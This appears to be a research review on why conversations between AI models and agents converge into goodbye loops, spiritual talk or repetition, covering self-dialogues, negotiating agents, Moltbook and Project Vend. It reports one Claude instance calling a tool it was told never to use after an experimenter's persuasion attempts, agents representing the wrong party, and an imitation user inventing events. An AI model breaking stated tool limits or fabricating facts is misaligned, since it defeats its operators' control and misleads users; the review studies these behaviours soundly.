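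Another model played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subject areas. During coding and writing help, the models stayed close to their usual assistant character. They drifted away from it when the simulated user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about AI self-awareness. The pattern was the same for all three models tested, regardless of which of three models played the user.

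The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in how close the model's next reply was to the assistant end. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model near that end, while demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. The earlier conversation could still matter, because successive messages from one user tend to be alike and the analysis doesn't separate the effect of the latest message from that of earlier ones.

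If one instance in a self-dialogue answers a coding question with more code, the other has a new bounded request to work on. If it instead asks what the exchange feels like, it invites a reply further from the assistant's usual character, which may then prompt a stranger question. This could explain why a task keeps a conversation on track for a while before it quickly drifts, though the researchers didn't test this with two copies of one model.

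When researchers pushed the activations far from the assistant end, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, poetic prose. Their prose looks a lot like the late messages in Anthropic's open-ended runs, although Claude wasn't tested in this experiment.

But staying in character doesn't keep a conversation varied. GPT-5.2 sounded like an assistant throughout its climbing loop, and some OLMo checkpoints repeated polite offers of help word for word. The conversations in this experiment were also shorter than 22 turns, which is how long it took for a decision system to appear in GPT-5.2's restricted run.

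### Agents that buy, sell and change roles

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents goals much closer to ordinary business. An agent here is a model that can use tools as well as write messages. One agent acted for a customer and the other for a seller, and they negotiated over a hotel room, a car or supplies for a company. Each had private instructions about its goals and could end the conversation. The seller's agent could also look up stock and prices, so the conversations were not strictly closed loops.

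Of more than 2,500 conversations, 93% ended in a completed deal. The agents rarely needed more than 10 turns each, which is very different from 30 turns of farewells. However, many agents lost track of which party they represented. In one hotel booking, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

The researchers call this echoing. They used a judge model to detect it in the completed conversations, and its labels matched those of human reviewers in 91% of the cases they checked. The judge found echoing in 5–70% of conversations, depending on the model tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was 64–73% in every kind of deal, while GPT-4o's was 58% for cars but only 17% for company supplies. Rates were also lower when a doctor and a patient discussed symptoms, perhaps because the two roles are harder to confuse.

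Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. That can't be a general threshold, because most conversations ended too soon afterwards for echoing to start much later. Conversations with echoing were slightly longer than those without (9.6 turns compared with 8.7), but a longer conversation also has more turns in which echoing can occur.

More careful instructions helped only a little. In one version of the hotel booking, the customer's agent was told to represent only the customer and ignore the hotel's revenue, but models prone to echoing still echoed. Reasoning before each reply also made little difference. Models that reasoned had an average echoing rate of 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for models that did not.

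Making each agent state its role in a separate field with every reply worked better. In tests with GPT and Claude Sonnet models, this brought the rate down to 9%. The role was already in the system prompt, so the reminder added nothing new. This kind of convergence therefore doesn't seem to come from a lack of information.

These results are compatible with the finding that bounded tasks keep a model in character, because the characters are different. Helping with code calls for the role that developers trained the model to play, while acting as a hotel guest calls for a different one. Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that this may be because training data contains more examples of the business side. If so, a task keeps a model in character mainly when it matches a role the model already tends towards. GPT-5.2's climbing conversation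 fits this explanation, because both instances tried to be the one giving advice.

### When the task has no end

The trading agents had a recognisable end to their work and a way to stop once they reached it, while the climbing instances had neither. Each may be of little use without the other. The two instances of GPT-5.2 finished their sentence about gym grades but had to keep replying. Opus 4 had no task in Anthropic's open-ended runs, yet it usually ended the conversation after about seven turns when the script allowed it to.

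A task with a clear goal can also run forever if the model never reaches the goal. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scan of 6,549 agent projects for endless loops and traces 68 such failures to a repeated step without a firm limit. One program kept asking a model for a plan until it received one in a format it could read. If the replies kept arriving in the wrong format, the requests would continue indefinitely.

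## Human turns, imitation users and empty messages

A person who joins two stuck models might help by telling them something they don't know, such as what happened that morning. The person might also help by changing the subject, which takes no special knowledge, or just by writing differently from a language model and not answering every goodbye with another. In most reports, a human turn does all three at once. A few unusual cases help to separate these explanations, including one in which the user only ever wrote "hi".

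### Six characters in one robot

An early report of a human getting models out of a loop comes from robotics. In *From Text to Motion*, Yoshida, Masumori and Ikegami (2023) connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to a humanoid robot called Alter3. GPT-4 played six characters for the robot: a physicist, a chemist, a programmer, a poet, an artist and a ten-year-old girl. Each character had a long-term memory and could make plans. Visitors to an artificial life conference in Sapporo in July 2023 could talk to the robot. When nobody was there, the characters talked to each other.

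Yoshida and colleagues plotted the most common words for every 100 steps of a conversation the characters had without human input. "Art" and "learn" were prominent at first, then "cultural" and "human", and after 300 steps the characters said almost nothing except goodbye. The researchers called this the "good-bye" attractor, about a year and a half before Anthropic described the "spiritual bliss" attractor. They report that a conversation stayed in this state until a human introduced a new topic.

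They don't report how many conversations got stuck, how many of those a human restarted, or how long the new topics lasted. According to its caption, the word plot also covers a conversation between "humans and agents". If visitors were still joining in occasionally, their turns didn't permanently stop the goodbyes.

The human turns brought both a person and a topic, so the report can't show which mattered. Because a language model receives only text, the fact that a visitor is human can matter only through what they write, when they write it, and how the script labels it. A useful test would save a conversation that had reached the goodbyes and continue it three times from there, once with a visitor's question, once with a question written by another copy of GPT-4, and once with just "go on".

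Visitors often began with a greeting, asked what the robot liked, or made small talk. These turns contain very little information, but a greeting naturally restarts a conversation after a goodbye, and a question about preferences calls for an answer. This suggests the visitors helped more by steering the conversation than by supplying facts.

Yoshida and colleagues also changed the conversation without adding any text. When the characters spoke in a fixed order, the same topics kept recurring. When the order was random, the researchers found the conversation more creative. Picking one of six speakers at random adds at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits per turn, and those bits contain nothing about chemistry or art. The choice can still change the conversation, because the poet may have to answer a remark that the programmer would otherwise have answered.

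The evidence for this is thin. It consists of two-dimensional plots of 1,536-dimensional embeddings, and reducing that many dimensions to two can distort the distances between messages. The researchers don't report a measure of variety or the number of runs.

Later experiments cast doubt on whether disrupting the procedure generally prevents convergence. Paraphrasing loops continued to cycle when the script chose the prompt at random or rotated four different models. When Kong and colleagues penalised models for returning to recent content, semantic diversity within a conversation (how far apart in meaning its messages were) averaged 0.110 over 200 rounds, compared with 0.144 without the penalty. The evidence that a new topic can redirect a conversation is stronger, since Kaplanski's inserted paragraphs probably changed where some two-speaker loops ended. But a script inserted those paragraphs,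 so redirecting a conversation may not require a human either.

### Taking over one side of a conversation

In *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, Henry Zhang (2026) describes a weekend project in which he linked two instances of Claude and could replace either one's message with his own. He started the conversations with "Hello there" and tried Claude Sonnet 4.0, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He gives no run counts and doesn't present the project as a scientific study, so the results are best treated as anecdotes.

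In one run, two instances of Sonnet 4.0 disagreed about which of them was Claude. After two exchanges, one conceded that it was the human user. From then on, it asked for advice about working from home, described its struggles with household chores, and thanked the other instance for its tips.

Zhang then interrupted to say that the instances were wasting GPU time in a needless loop. The instance playing the human apologised, called the remark "inappropriate and inaccurate", and defended the conversation.

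The remark was accurate and came from outside the loop, but it gave the instances nothing else to talk about. It also contradicted many earlier messages in which one side had called the advice useful. A model that continues in the style of those messages will tend to defend them.

A person who tells two models that they are stuck in a loop may only be repeating what the models have already written. Two instances of Sonnet 4.5 agreed that their conversation was unproductive and explained why each goodbye led to another, but then kept saying goodbye for dozens of exchanges. Their messages shrank to single words, then to thumbs-up emoji, and finally to the text "[No response]".

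Offering a subject might work better. In another loop, one instance of Sonnet 4.0 kept writing that it had no new questions or topics, and the other kept accepting this. A visitor could have supplied a topic, although the first instance had already learned about thousands in training.

A productive new topic doesn't have to come from a person, but it may only delay the end of the conversation. One instance of Opus 4.6 proposed a debate with another about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, and the argument developed over more than 20 exchanges. One side caught the other using a different theory of categories than it had used earlier, when they argued about which of them was Claude. They still began saying goodbye eventually.

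Instances of Opus 4.6 also guessed that a person was running the experiment and addressed that person directly. They apologised, suggested that the person get some sleep, and offered to help with any normal message. Addressing a human who didn't reply was not enough to end the loop, and the instances kept saying goodbye, now for the person they thought was watching. In one run, the two instances ended up sending "hi" back and forth, as if greeting the person behind the script.

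### Exits that nobody was supposed to use

In some runs, Zhang gave the instances four tools for leaving the conversation. According to their descriptions, one must never be used, and using the others would kill puppies, cost $10,000, or force an intern to run across the building. Some system prompts also instructed the instances to end useless conversations because these were bad for business.

Zhang observed that conversations became repetitive sooner when the tools were available, even if no instance used one. Sonnet 4.0 once called the forbidden shutdown tool, but no model called any of the three tools described as causing harm.

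Zhang's instances could leave only by breaking a rule or apparently hurting someone, and the tool descriptions brought up leaving from the start. That may be why this looks like the opposite of Anthropic's result with Opus 4, where the option to leave mostly kept instances out of the later stages.

Zhang thinks the tools made the conversation look like a test, so the instances became more guarded. This is plausible, because Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the harmful options seemed designed to test whether it would give in to manipulation. The extra instructions about ending useless conversations could also explain the difference. The claim that tools speed up the loops is only Zhang's impression, because there are no turn counts for matched runs.

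Zhang also tried to persuade the models to use the forbidden tool. Writing as one instance, he argued that developers wouldn't provide a tool and then ban it, so the ban must be a mistake. The other instance called this a rationalisation. He then wrote messages for both sides so that they appeared to agree, but when an instance next wrote its own message, it still refused. His turns steered the conversation towards the tools, but the models' refusals became more careful with each new argument.

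In another run, Zhang posed as Claude and quoted a tool's description word for word. Opus 4.6 concluded that he must be the human who had written the description. The conclusion was correct but badly reasoned, because another Claude with the same instructions would also have had the wording. The loop continued even after that message. In this case at least, the model labeled its partner as human without behaving very differently.

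A person can also take part without contributing any text. In *I Ran Manual Bridge Experiments on Claude Opus*, the experimenter copied messages by hand between two instances of Claude Opus 4.5. If the copies are exact, the loop is as closed as one run by a script. The experimenter warns that a human router could introduce selection bias, for example by choosing which conversations to keep. The post offers its observations as hypotheses because there were only two pairs of instances per condition.

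### A model that plays the user

If a conversation needs one side to behave like a user, another model could play that part. The MATS survey tried this by asking one of the two instances to act as a user. This was expected to restore something like an ordinary chat.

Grok's conversation began with a bored office worker asking for help with pivot tables in Excel. Several turns later, the instances were discussing fantasy football, a difficult opponent in the video game *Elden Ring*, sausages cooked in beer, and electronic music. These subjects were more varied than those in most self-dialogues, but the later messages kept returning to the same few items, with more capitals and emoji. The ending resembled those of Grok's open-ended conversations, but with sports and gaming slang instead of the cosmic vocabulary.

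The imitation user also made up events outside the conversation. It announced a link to a video of the game in one message and claimed in a later one to have watched it. It said the player had died 62 times in one message and 78 times in another. A real player could have reported something the model could not have known, such as what went wrong in last night's game. Grok's details came from the same weights as the rest of the conversation. They may have kept the conversation varied for longer, but they added no information about any actual game.

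In Claude's version, the instance playing an office worker soon found creative ways to leave. The two instances exchanged hearts and a hug, said goodbye, and thanked each other "for whatever this was". The office worker then closed the laptop and went back to the spreadsheet. The role added details like these, but the instances still spent much of the excerpt saying goodbye.

The survey shows only one excerpt per model, too little to tell whether imitation users usually delay convergence. The role does seem to have changed the subject, because neither excerpt turned to cosmic unity. Zhang's Sonnet 4.0 run was an accidental version of the same set-up, and it settled into productivity advice.

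A more realistic imitation might work better. Anthropic tested how well its models could imitate users of Claude Code, its programming assistant. A model received a description of a real user and a summary of each of that user's messages, then wrote the messages in full. The same model then had to tell the real transcript from the imitation. More capable models were better at detecting the imitations, but their ability to write convincing ones improved more slowly.

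Claude Mythos Preview made its imitation users more convincing with typing errors, short messages, unexplained commands and long file paths. Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook many of these features for signs of AI writing. Unlike a typing error, which is only a matter of style, a real file path refers to something on a particular computer. In Anthropic's test, some of this information came from real users through the summaries, but an imitation user in a self-dialogue would have to invent it.

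The test also doesn't show that models treat imitation users differently during a conversation. The judge knew that one transcript in each pair was fake and had to find it, whereas a model in a conversation replies to a single message that may look a little too polished.

### A user who only writes "hi"

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes conversations in which the user repeatedly wrote "hi". This is almost the reverse of an imitation user, because the messages came from outside the model but had almost no content.

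Earlier versions of Claude had reacted to this very differently in one-off tests. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote irritated replies, warned that it would stop responding, and then sent "[No response]". Claude Opus 3 described the exchange as a kind of meditation and invited the user to move on whenever they were ready. Opus 4 kept count of the greetings and gave a fun fact about each number, while Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies.

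Anthropic then studied Mythos Preview's responses on a larger scale and found a fairly consistent pattern:

1. For about seven turns, the model remarked on the repeated greetings and seemed unsure what to do with them.
2. It then chose a way to keep the conversation entertaining, such as a story, a newsletter or a series of facts.
3. It expanded on this for 50 to 100 turns, often building up to a big event at a round number.
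4. Eventually, its replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi".

The middle stage could be elaborate. In one conversation, the animals of a land called Hi-topia set out to confront a villain named Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. In another, a tower gained one floor with every greeting until it passed Mars and Saturn and reached a door at the top. The model then replaced the tower with a garden and described 36 mornings, evenings and nights there. A third conversation had a schedule, with a haiku at turn 15, a screenplay at turn 20 and "Transcendence" at turn 50.

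Very little of this can have come from the user. After a few dozen greetings, the next one is almost certain. If the model gave it a probability of 99%, it would carry −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.015, bits of information. A hundred such greetings would carry about 1.5 bits, less than two coin tosses. Only the number of greetings changed on the user's side, and the model made heavy use of that number.

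In an ordinary self-dialogue, the model gets no outside information and its partner has the same habits. The "hi" test also gave the model little information, but it replaced that partner with a user who never praised the story, matched the model's mood or said goodbye.

In Mythos Preview's self-dialogues, the small tasks that instances invented lasted only a few turns, but with a user who wrote nothing but "hi", the model kept its invented project going for dozens of turns. This is good evidence that a shortage of new information doesn't by itself make a conversation narrow within 30 turns. A partner that agrees, redirects and says goodbye may contribute much more to the narrowing.

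The difference could have other causes. One model controlled the whole story, so it never had to fit its plans around someone else's. The model had also in effect given itself a task. It could treat each "hi" as a request for the next episode, and the count provided milestones.

The messages probably didn't have to come from a person either, since a script could send the same word. The model received user turns that didn't respond to anything it had written. During the long middle stage, it often tried to get a different response, telling the user it would gladly answer anything other than "hi". Its stories were frequently about loneliness or a wish to be heard.

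The conversations did eventually narrow, which fits the claim that a lack of input alone will make conversations converge in time. But some may have become quieter because the story was over. In the conversation with the planned schedule, the model held its Transcendence ceremony at turn 49 and then deliberately wrote shorter, quieter entries, which looks more like an epilogue than running out of things to write.

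Anthropic calls the conversations creative and unique. Events do vary within each conversation, but there is less variety between conversations. The published examples rely heavily on counting, ceremonies and a growing cast of characters, many of them animals. A duck in one story and a prime number in another are both called Doug. A study comparing these conversations with each other might therefore find quite a lot of convergence.

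Anthropic doesn't give the number of conversations or a measure of how varied they were. Mythos Preview wrote several of the published summaries itself, and a summary that lists the most memorable events can make a long, repetitive transcript seem livelier than it was.

### When the first message is nearly empty

Claude Opus 5 can write a long text in response to almost no input. In Austin's Nerdy Things' *Claude Opus 5 Dangling Document Effect* (2026), a blogger sent the model only three dashes, and it sometimes replied with a complete essay, a technical specification or a made-up interview. One reply was a 10,601-character short story about a woman named Marisol. The blogger then had Claude run the test systematically, with 649 requests through Amazon's service and 720 through Anthropic's.

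A message of three dashes differs slightly from an empty one. People use a line of dashes to separate parts of a document, so the model may treat them as a sign that a document should follow. But the dashes don't mention Marisol or suggest a plot, so Opus 5 didn't need facts from the user to write a story.

A model can also get information from elsewhere when the message is nearly empty. In *What Claude Saw Below*, a user sent Opus 5 similarly open-ended prompts and received a story, some mathematics and an invented dialogue about a paper that the user had worked on. The account's saved memory contained names, events and work projects, which strongly influenced the replies. Such memory has to be switched off when empty messages are used to test what a model produces without input.

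These were single replies, so they can't show how long the variety would last. In a long conversation, the effect of an almost empty message depends on what came before it. Mythos Preview answered an early "hi" with an adventure and a late one with an emoji. In Zhang's runs, two instances of Opus 4.6 exchanged invisible characters after they finished their goodbyes, and neither responded to the blank messages by starting something new. Interrupting a loop with an empty turn may therefore do little unless the script also removes some of the history.

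### People who took an instance's place

The most direct way to test the effect of a human partner would be to repeat Anthropic's self-dialogues with a person in place of one instance. Ereshkigal, a forum user who had worked part-time on training AI models, tried this for three days after reading about spiritual bliss in Anthropic's system card. In the post announcing the experiment, she called it imperfect, offered observations but no firm conclusions, and did not say how the conversation had ended.

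Even with a full transcript, this would be hard to interpret, because she knew what ending to expect and might have steered the conversation towards or away from it without meaning to. A better version would use several people who hadn't heard of spiritual bliss and compare their conversations with self-dialogues that began the same way.

A person might also narrow a conversation. A psychiatrist claimed in a forum post to have brought language models to silence through ordinary dialogue, without special instructions or any need for spiritual talk first. The post doesn't name the models, include a transcript or describe the psychiatrist's messages, so nobody can repeat the attempt.

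*The Bliss Attractor as Entropy Minimum*, a longer essay written with substantial help from Claude, treats the same possibility as an open question. It argues that each reply makes the next one easier to predict, until only repetition or silence remains. On this view, spiritual talk is only how two models reach that point without guidance, and a person might lead a model to silence faster through their pacing and the kinds of questions they ask.

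The essay predicts that token entropy, the model's uncertainty about each next token, will fall steadily over the turns of a self-dialogue. It reports no measurements, but someone with access to the model's probabilities could test this.

The "hi" test doesn't fit a simple version of the argument. Its user sent some of the shortest and most predictable messages possible, yet the replies became more elaborate for dozens of turns before they shrank. This suggests that short messages with little content won't reliably make a model go silent. The result doesn't refute the prediction about entropy, since a long story can be easy to predict from one word to the next.

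| Case | Did the turn come from outside? | Did it carry information? | Did it change the course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor brings the Alter3 characters a topic (Yoshida and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, though often little | Reportedly ended the goodbyes, for an unknown time |
| Random speaking order in Alter3 | No text added | None about any subject | Conversation seemed more varied |
| Remark about wasted GPU cycles (Zhang) | Yes | A criticism, but no new subject | No |
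| Arguments for using a forbidden exit tool | Yes | Arguments, but no outside facts | Drew more detailed refusals |
| One instance plays a user (MATS survey) | No | Only invented details | New subjects, but still slang or goodbyes |
| User repeats "hi" (Anthropic) | Yes | Almost none | Long stories, then emoji or "hi" |
| Three dashes sent to Opus 5 (Austin's Nerdy Things) | Yes | Almost none | Sometimes a whole document, in a single reply |
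| Person replaces one instance (Ereshkigal) | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Person leads a model to silence | Yes | Unknown | Claimed, without a transcript |

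## Agents with tools, memory and live information

Some AI agents run for days or weeks and receive new text from customers, web pages, saved notes or other agents, without an experimenter inserting it. If conversations converge because nothing new comes in, these agents should get stuck mostly when little new text is arriving.

A tool gives an agent new input only if the agent uses it and the output contains something new. A web search can return this morning's weather, but a memory tool returns only what the agent saved earlier. A post by another agent may contain a fact that the agent reading it didn't have. But if the two agents run on similar models, the post will probably also contain stock phrases and favourite subjects that they share.

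### Overnight conversations in an office shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Employees used Slack, a workplace messaging service, to ask for products and report problems. Anthropic gave Claudius a tool for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

In the second phase, Claudius could use a web browser, look up customer records and see what each item had cost. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel where the two agents talked to each other.

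Staff sometimes woke up to find that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash announced an ultimate final achievement after 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius confirmed it, repeated Cash's slogans and listed results including growth from $0 to $527, a business on four continents and 27 notes about the journey. Anthropic points out that this resembles Claude Opus 4's spiritual bliss.

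The timing fits the idea that the agents drifted when customers stopped writing. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many such nights there were or compare customer messages by day and by night. It also opened a shop in London, where the working day starts at about 1 a.m. in San Francisco, so customers there may have been writing during some of these nights.

Access to live information didn't prevent the drift. The agents could have searched the web, though Anthropic doesn't say whether they did during those nights. When business figures came up, the agents made them part of the celebration, much as GPT-5.2 got stuck while still using the vocabulary of climbing. If the 27 notes existed, the agents had been using a tool all along, but it could only return their own words.

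Adding a second agent may have mattered more than the lack of customers. In the first phase, Claudius had no other agent to talk to, so a quiet night probably left it with nothing to answer. Once Cash was added, every message from one agent gave the other a reason to reply. Both ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots. Clothius, an agent with the clearly separate role of designing merchandise, worked out better.

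Anthropic eventually stopped the all-night talk with "more aggressive prompting". Such prompting adds no new information about the world, so a lack of information was probably not the main problem. But Anthropic also replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 during this phase, and spiritual bliss had disappeared from Claude's conversations with itself by the 4.5 generation, so the new model may explain some of the improvement.

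### Agents without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) studied agents that each ran alone, with no customers or assigned work. A script called each agent ten times. Each call ended with a private note, which the agent received at the start of the next call. The agent also kept its full history. The system prompt included the words "You have no external task and can do what you want".

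Szeider ran six models three times each, giving each agent a memory database and a tool for sending messages to a human operator. The operator gave short answers but couldn't write first, so outside text entered only in reply to the agent's messages.

| Model | Messages to the operator per run | Memory operations per run | What the three runs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 30.7 | Two experimented on their own abilities, one philosophised about its nature |
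| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7.7 | 38.7 | All philosophised about their nature |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3 | 32.0 | Two philosophised, one experimented on itself |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 34.7 | All carried out projects |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 | 16.0 | One of each |
| o3 | 0.7 | 20.3 | All carried out projects |

The agents used their memory far more often than they wrote to the operator, so most of their tool use brought in no outside information.

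OpenAI's o3 sent only about two messages in its three runs combined, yet one of those runs kept making progress for all ten cycles. In that run, the agent started with how ants leave scent trails to food and proposed adding a scent that repels. It turned the idea into an algorithm, analysed it mathematically and wrote a Python simulation. It could not run the code, but found four bugs by working through it step by step.

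Opus 4.1 asked for more input and used it. In one run, it connected its own nature to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof. The operator challenged the connection, and the agent moved on to scientific theories of consciousness. Later, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent began writing about how an ending gives things meaning. The operator's replies changed what the agent discussed next, but it was still writing about itself overall.

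Of the six models, those that wrote to the operator most also spent the most time reflecting on their own nature. An agent that wonders about its purpose has more reason to ask the person who started it, so this correlation doesn't show that the operator's replies caused the self-reflection.

The runs don't seem to have become repetitive. The script compared an agent's reflections between cycles and issued a warning when their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Szeider says this rarely happened, even though all six models ran at temperatures of 0.2 or lower. An average run contained roughly 7,500 to 14,000 words of responses, so the agents had many chances to repeat themselves.

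Ten cycles may still be too few to show what happens in the long run, as Szeider acknowledges. Three runs per model are also very few. The set-up differed from a self-dialogue in ways that could keep an agent going. The system prompt described the agent as made for "continuous exploration", and the agent had no partner to thank or say goodbye to.

### What Moltbook's agents read and wrote

The agents on Moltbook received far more text. Most of them use OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. A scheduler regularly makes the agent fetch instructions from Moltbook and check the forum, where it may comment or post. These checks happened every few hours at first and every 30 minutes from 5 February 2026.

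Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, inspected the software and concluded that an agent's posts depend mainly on what is in its context window at that moment, including stored memories, instructions, other agents' posts and a file describing its identity. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) adds that many agents also work as coding tools or personal assistants. Such an agent could post real news, such as a bug it found on its owner's computer that morning. Dube and colleagues coded a sample of 300 posts in more detail, and 103 were about the agent's own work or tasks.

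With all this text coming in, the forum did not converge on talk about AI. Dube and colleagues classified 62.9% of posts as discussing external subjects and 21.3% as AI agents discussing themselves. Comments were less varied in content than posts, and almost half were greetings, promotion or predictable replies that added little.

A post about an external subject such as inflation may contain no external information, because a model can write it entirely from its training. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) looked at links, which are a more direct sign of outside sources. It found 971,325 links in 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days. Nearly half went to one site in Moltbook's own ecosystem, and another 10% went to Moltbook itself. Wikipedia and the research archive arXiv together accounted for 0.18%.

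These figures probably understate how much the agents read, since an agent can summarise an article without linking to it. Many of the links look like automated spam. Still, the figures suggest that agents with internet access rarely used the forum to share outside sources.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether the posts became more alike. Within days, the average embedding of one day's posts was almost identical to the next day's. This alone is weak evidence of convergence, because an average over tens of thousands of posts will barely move even if every agent keeps changing the subject. Individual posts stayed far apart in meaning. Each post's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours rose for about three days and then levelled off.

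The forum as a whole therefore stayed varied, but individual agents may not have. Agents kept joining and leaving, so newcomers could have supplied variety while older agents repeated themselves. Li and colleagues compared the earlier and later posts of agents with at least ten posts, and found no general movement towards the forum's average. This comparison doesn't show whether each agent's own posts became more alike.

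Communities could also resemble each other even if the posts within each one are varied. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that AI and technology was the most common topic in 79.7% of the 863 communities with enough posts to analyse. This was true even of the communities named for philosophy and security, and the chess community discussed other topics but not chess.

### Did reading other agents change what an agent wrote?

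Li and colleagues also checked whether commenting on a post affected an agent's later writing. They compared the agent's posts before and after the comment, using windows such as 20 posts on each side. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning than the earlier ones to the post the agent had commented on. The result was about the same when they replaced that post with a random one from the same day. Upvotes had no measurable effect either.

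This is evidence that giving an agent new text doesn't guarantee a lasting effect. There could still be a brief effect, because a change in one or two posts would be hard to see in an average of 20. A brief effect would be consistent with Dube and colleagues' account, in which a post influences an agent only while it is in the agent's context window.

Even the immediate replies often had little to do with the original post. A classifier that Zerhoudi and colleagues used found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of pairs of posts and comments. Rephrasing was rare, at 1.3%, but became more common further down a thread. This resembles the repetition in self-dialogues, although few threads lasted long enough to show much of it. In 85.6% of threads with comments, nobody replied to a comment, and only about 0.5% reached a depth of three. (The crawler missed some nested comments, so the true figures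 may be slightly higher.)

Changes to Moltbook's instructions come closer to a natural experiment. The interval between agents' visits dropped from hours to 30 minutes, so they could receive new posts much more often. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the share of posts with any comment then fell from 90.1% to 32.0%, because the number of posts grew faster than the number of comments. This share measures attention to posts, not the range of subjects agents wrote about.

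They identified six instruction changes. Some appeared to have large effects. For example, daily posts fell 48% after the instructions told agents not to post "just because it's been a while". But agents still described themselves in similar ways, flattered each other and used the same vocabulary in different communities. These habits probably come from the models more than from any shortage of posts to read. It is hard to attribute any before-and-after difference to a single instruction, because the platform was changing quickly throughout and there was no unaffected group for comparison.

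### Human owners and a shutdown

Owners could also tell their agents what to post. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate these posts from scheduled ones by measuring how regularly each agent posted:

*coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ average interval*

Li classed agents with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a value above 1 as influenced by humans. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

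However, an agent can post irregularly with no human involved. Suppose it checks the forum every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. Its coefficient is then

*√(1 − p)*

An agent that posts at half of its visits has a coefficient of 0.71, and it would need to post at more than three quarters of them to count as autonomous. A platform outage can distort the coefficient even more. If an agent has 20 intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours because the forum was offline, its coefficient is 1.44, and it would count as human-influenced unless the calculation leaves out the outage.

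Moltbook went offline after a security breach, for about 44 hours according to Li. The platform reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents. The share of posts about consciousness fell from 10.2% before the shutdown to 4.0% afterwards, and Li concludes that these posts had depended on human effort.

That may be partly true, but the shutdown doesn't separate the two groups cleanly, since scheduled agents also needed their owners to reconnect them. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which group returned first. In one place it says the outage began on 31 January and ended on 3 February, which would be about 68 hours. A start on 1 February would fit the 44 hours. Promotional posts rose from 20.1% to 28.0% at the same time, so different agents may have been posting.

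If owners did encourage talk of consciousness, outside input led agents towards the same subject that Claude often reaches in a closed loop. Moltbook's own instructions also suggested starting a discussion about "AI/agent life", though only 1.4% of posts closely matched that suggestion. The amount of talk about consciousness on the forum therefore can't serve as a measure of how little new input the agents received.

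### A small forum built from Moltbook's prompts

The MATS survey includes a test of whether agents drift towards familiar themes in longer threads. It used a small simulated forum built from Moltbook's main prompts and some of its data. After about turn 20, Claude agents began discussing consciousness. Agents with names such as Nex and Sable described their thread as a proof of concept for collective consciousness and kept returning to the phrase "one late-night conversation at a time".

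The survey doesn't report the number of runs or compare these agents with the same agents without the forum data. It does show that a forum setting and posts from elsewhere don't necessarily keep Claude away from this subject. But those posts came from other agents, and according to the survey's author, conversations about consciousness were among the most upvoted on Moltbook, so the added text may have already contained the theme that the agents later settled on.

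The simulation also ran much longer than most real threads. Moltbook's agents could stop after one comment, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. The forum may have stayed varied partly because its conversations ended before they could narrow, regardless of how much new text arrived.

### The missing experiment

In running systems, the supply of new information rarely changes without other things changing too. A Moltbook agent with a steady flow of outside facts probably also has a job, saved memories and an owner who gives it instructions. When Claudius and Cash talked through the night, they may have had fewer customers, but their conversation history was also growing and nobody was awake to interrupt them.

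Selective reporting is also a problem, because a night of talk about eternal transcendence is probably more likely to be mentioned than one about drink prices. The Moltbook studies avoid much of this problem by using large collections of posts, but researchers can't see everything an agent read before writing.

No published experiment appears to have fed news or search results into an open-ended conversation between models and measured whether it converged less than a matched conversation without them. Shin's debates, which used passages from scientific abstracts, come fairly close, but Shin measured how well answers stuck to the evidence rather than whether the conversations converged. Giving agents an optional search tool wouldn't be enough to test this, since they might never use it. Even an unused tool can affect a conversation through its description, as Zhang suspected his exit tools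 did.

An experimenter could adapt the test suggested for the Alter3 robot by continuing one saved self-dialogue in three ways, adding that morning's headlines, headlines from before the model's training ended, or text by another copy of the model. If old headlines prevented convergence as well as new ones, the change of subject would matter more than the new facts.
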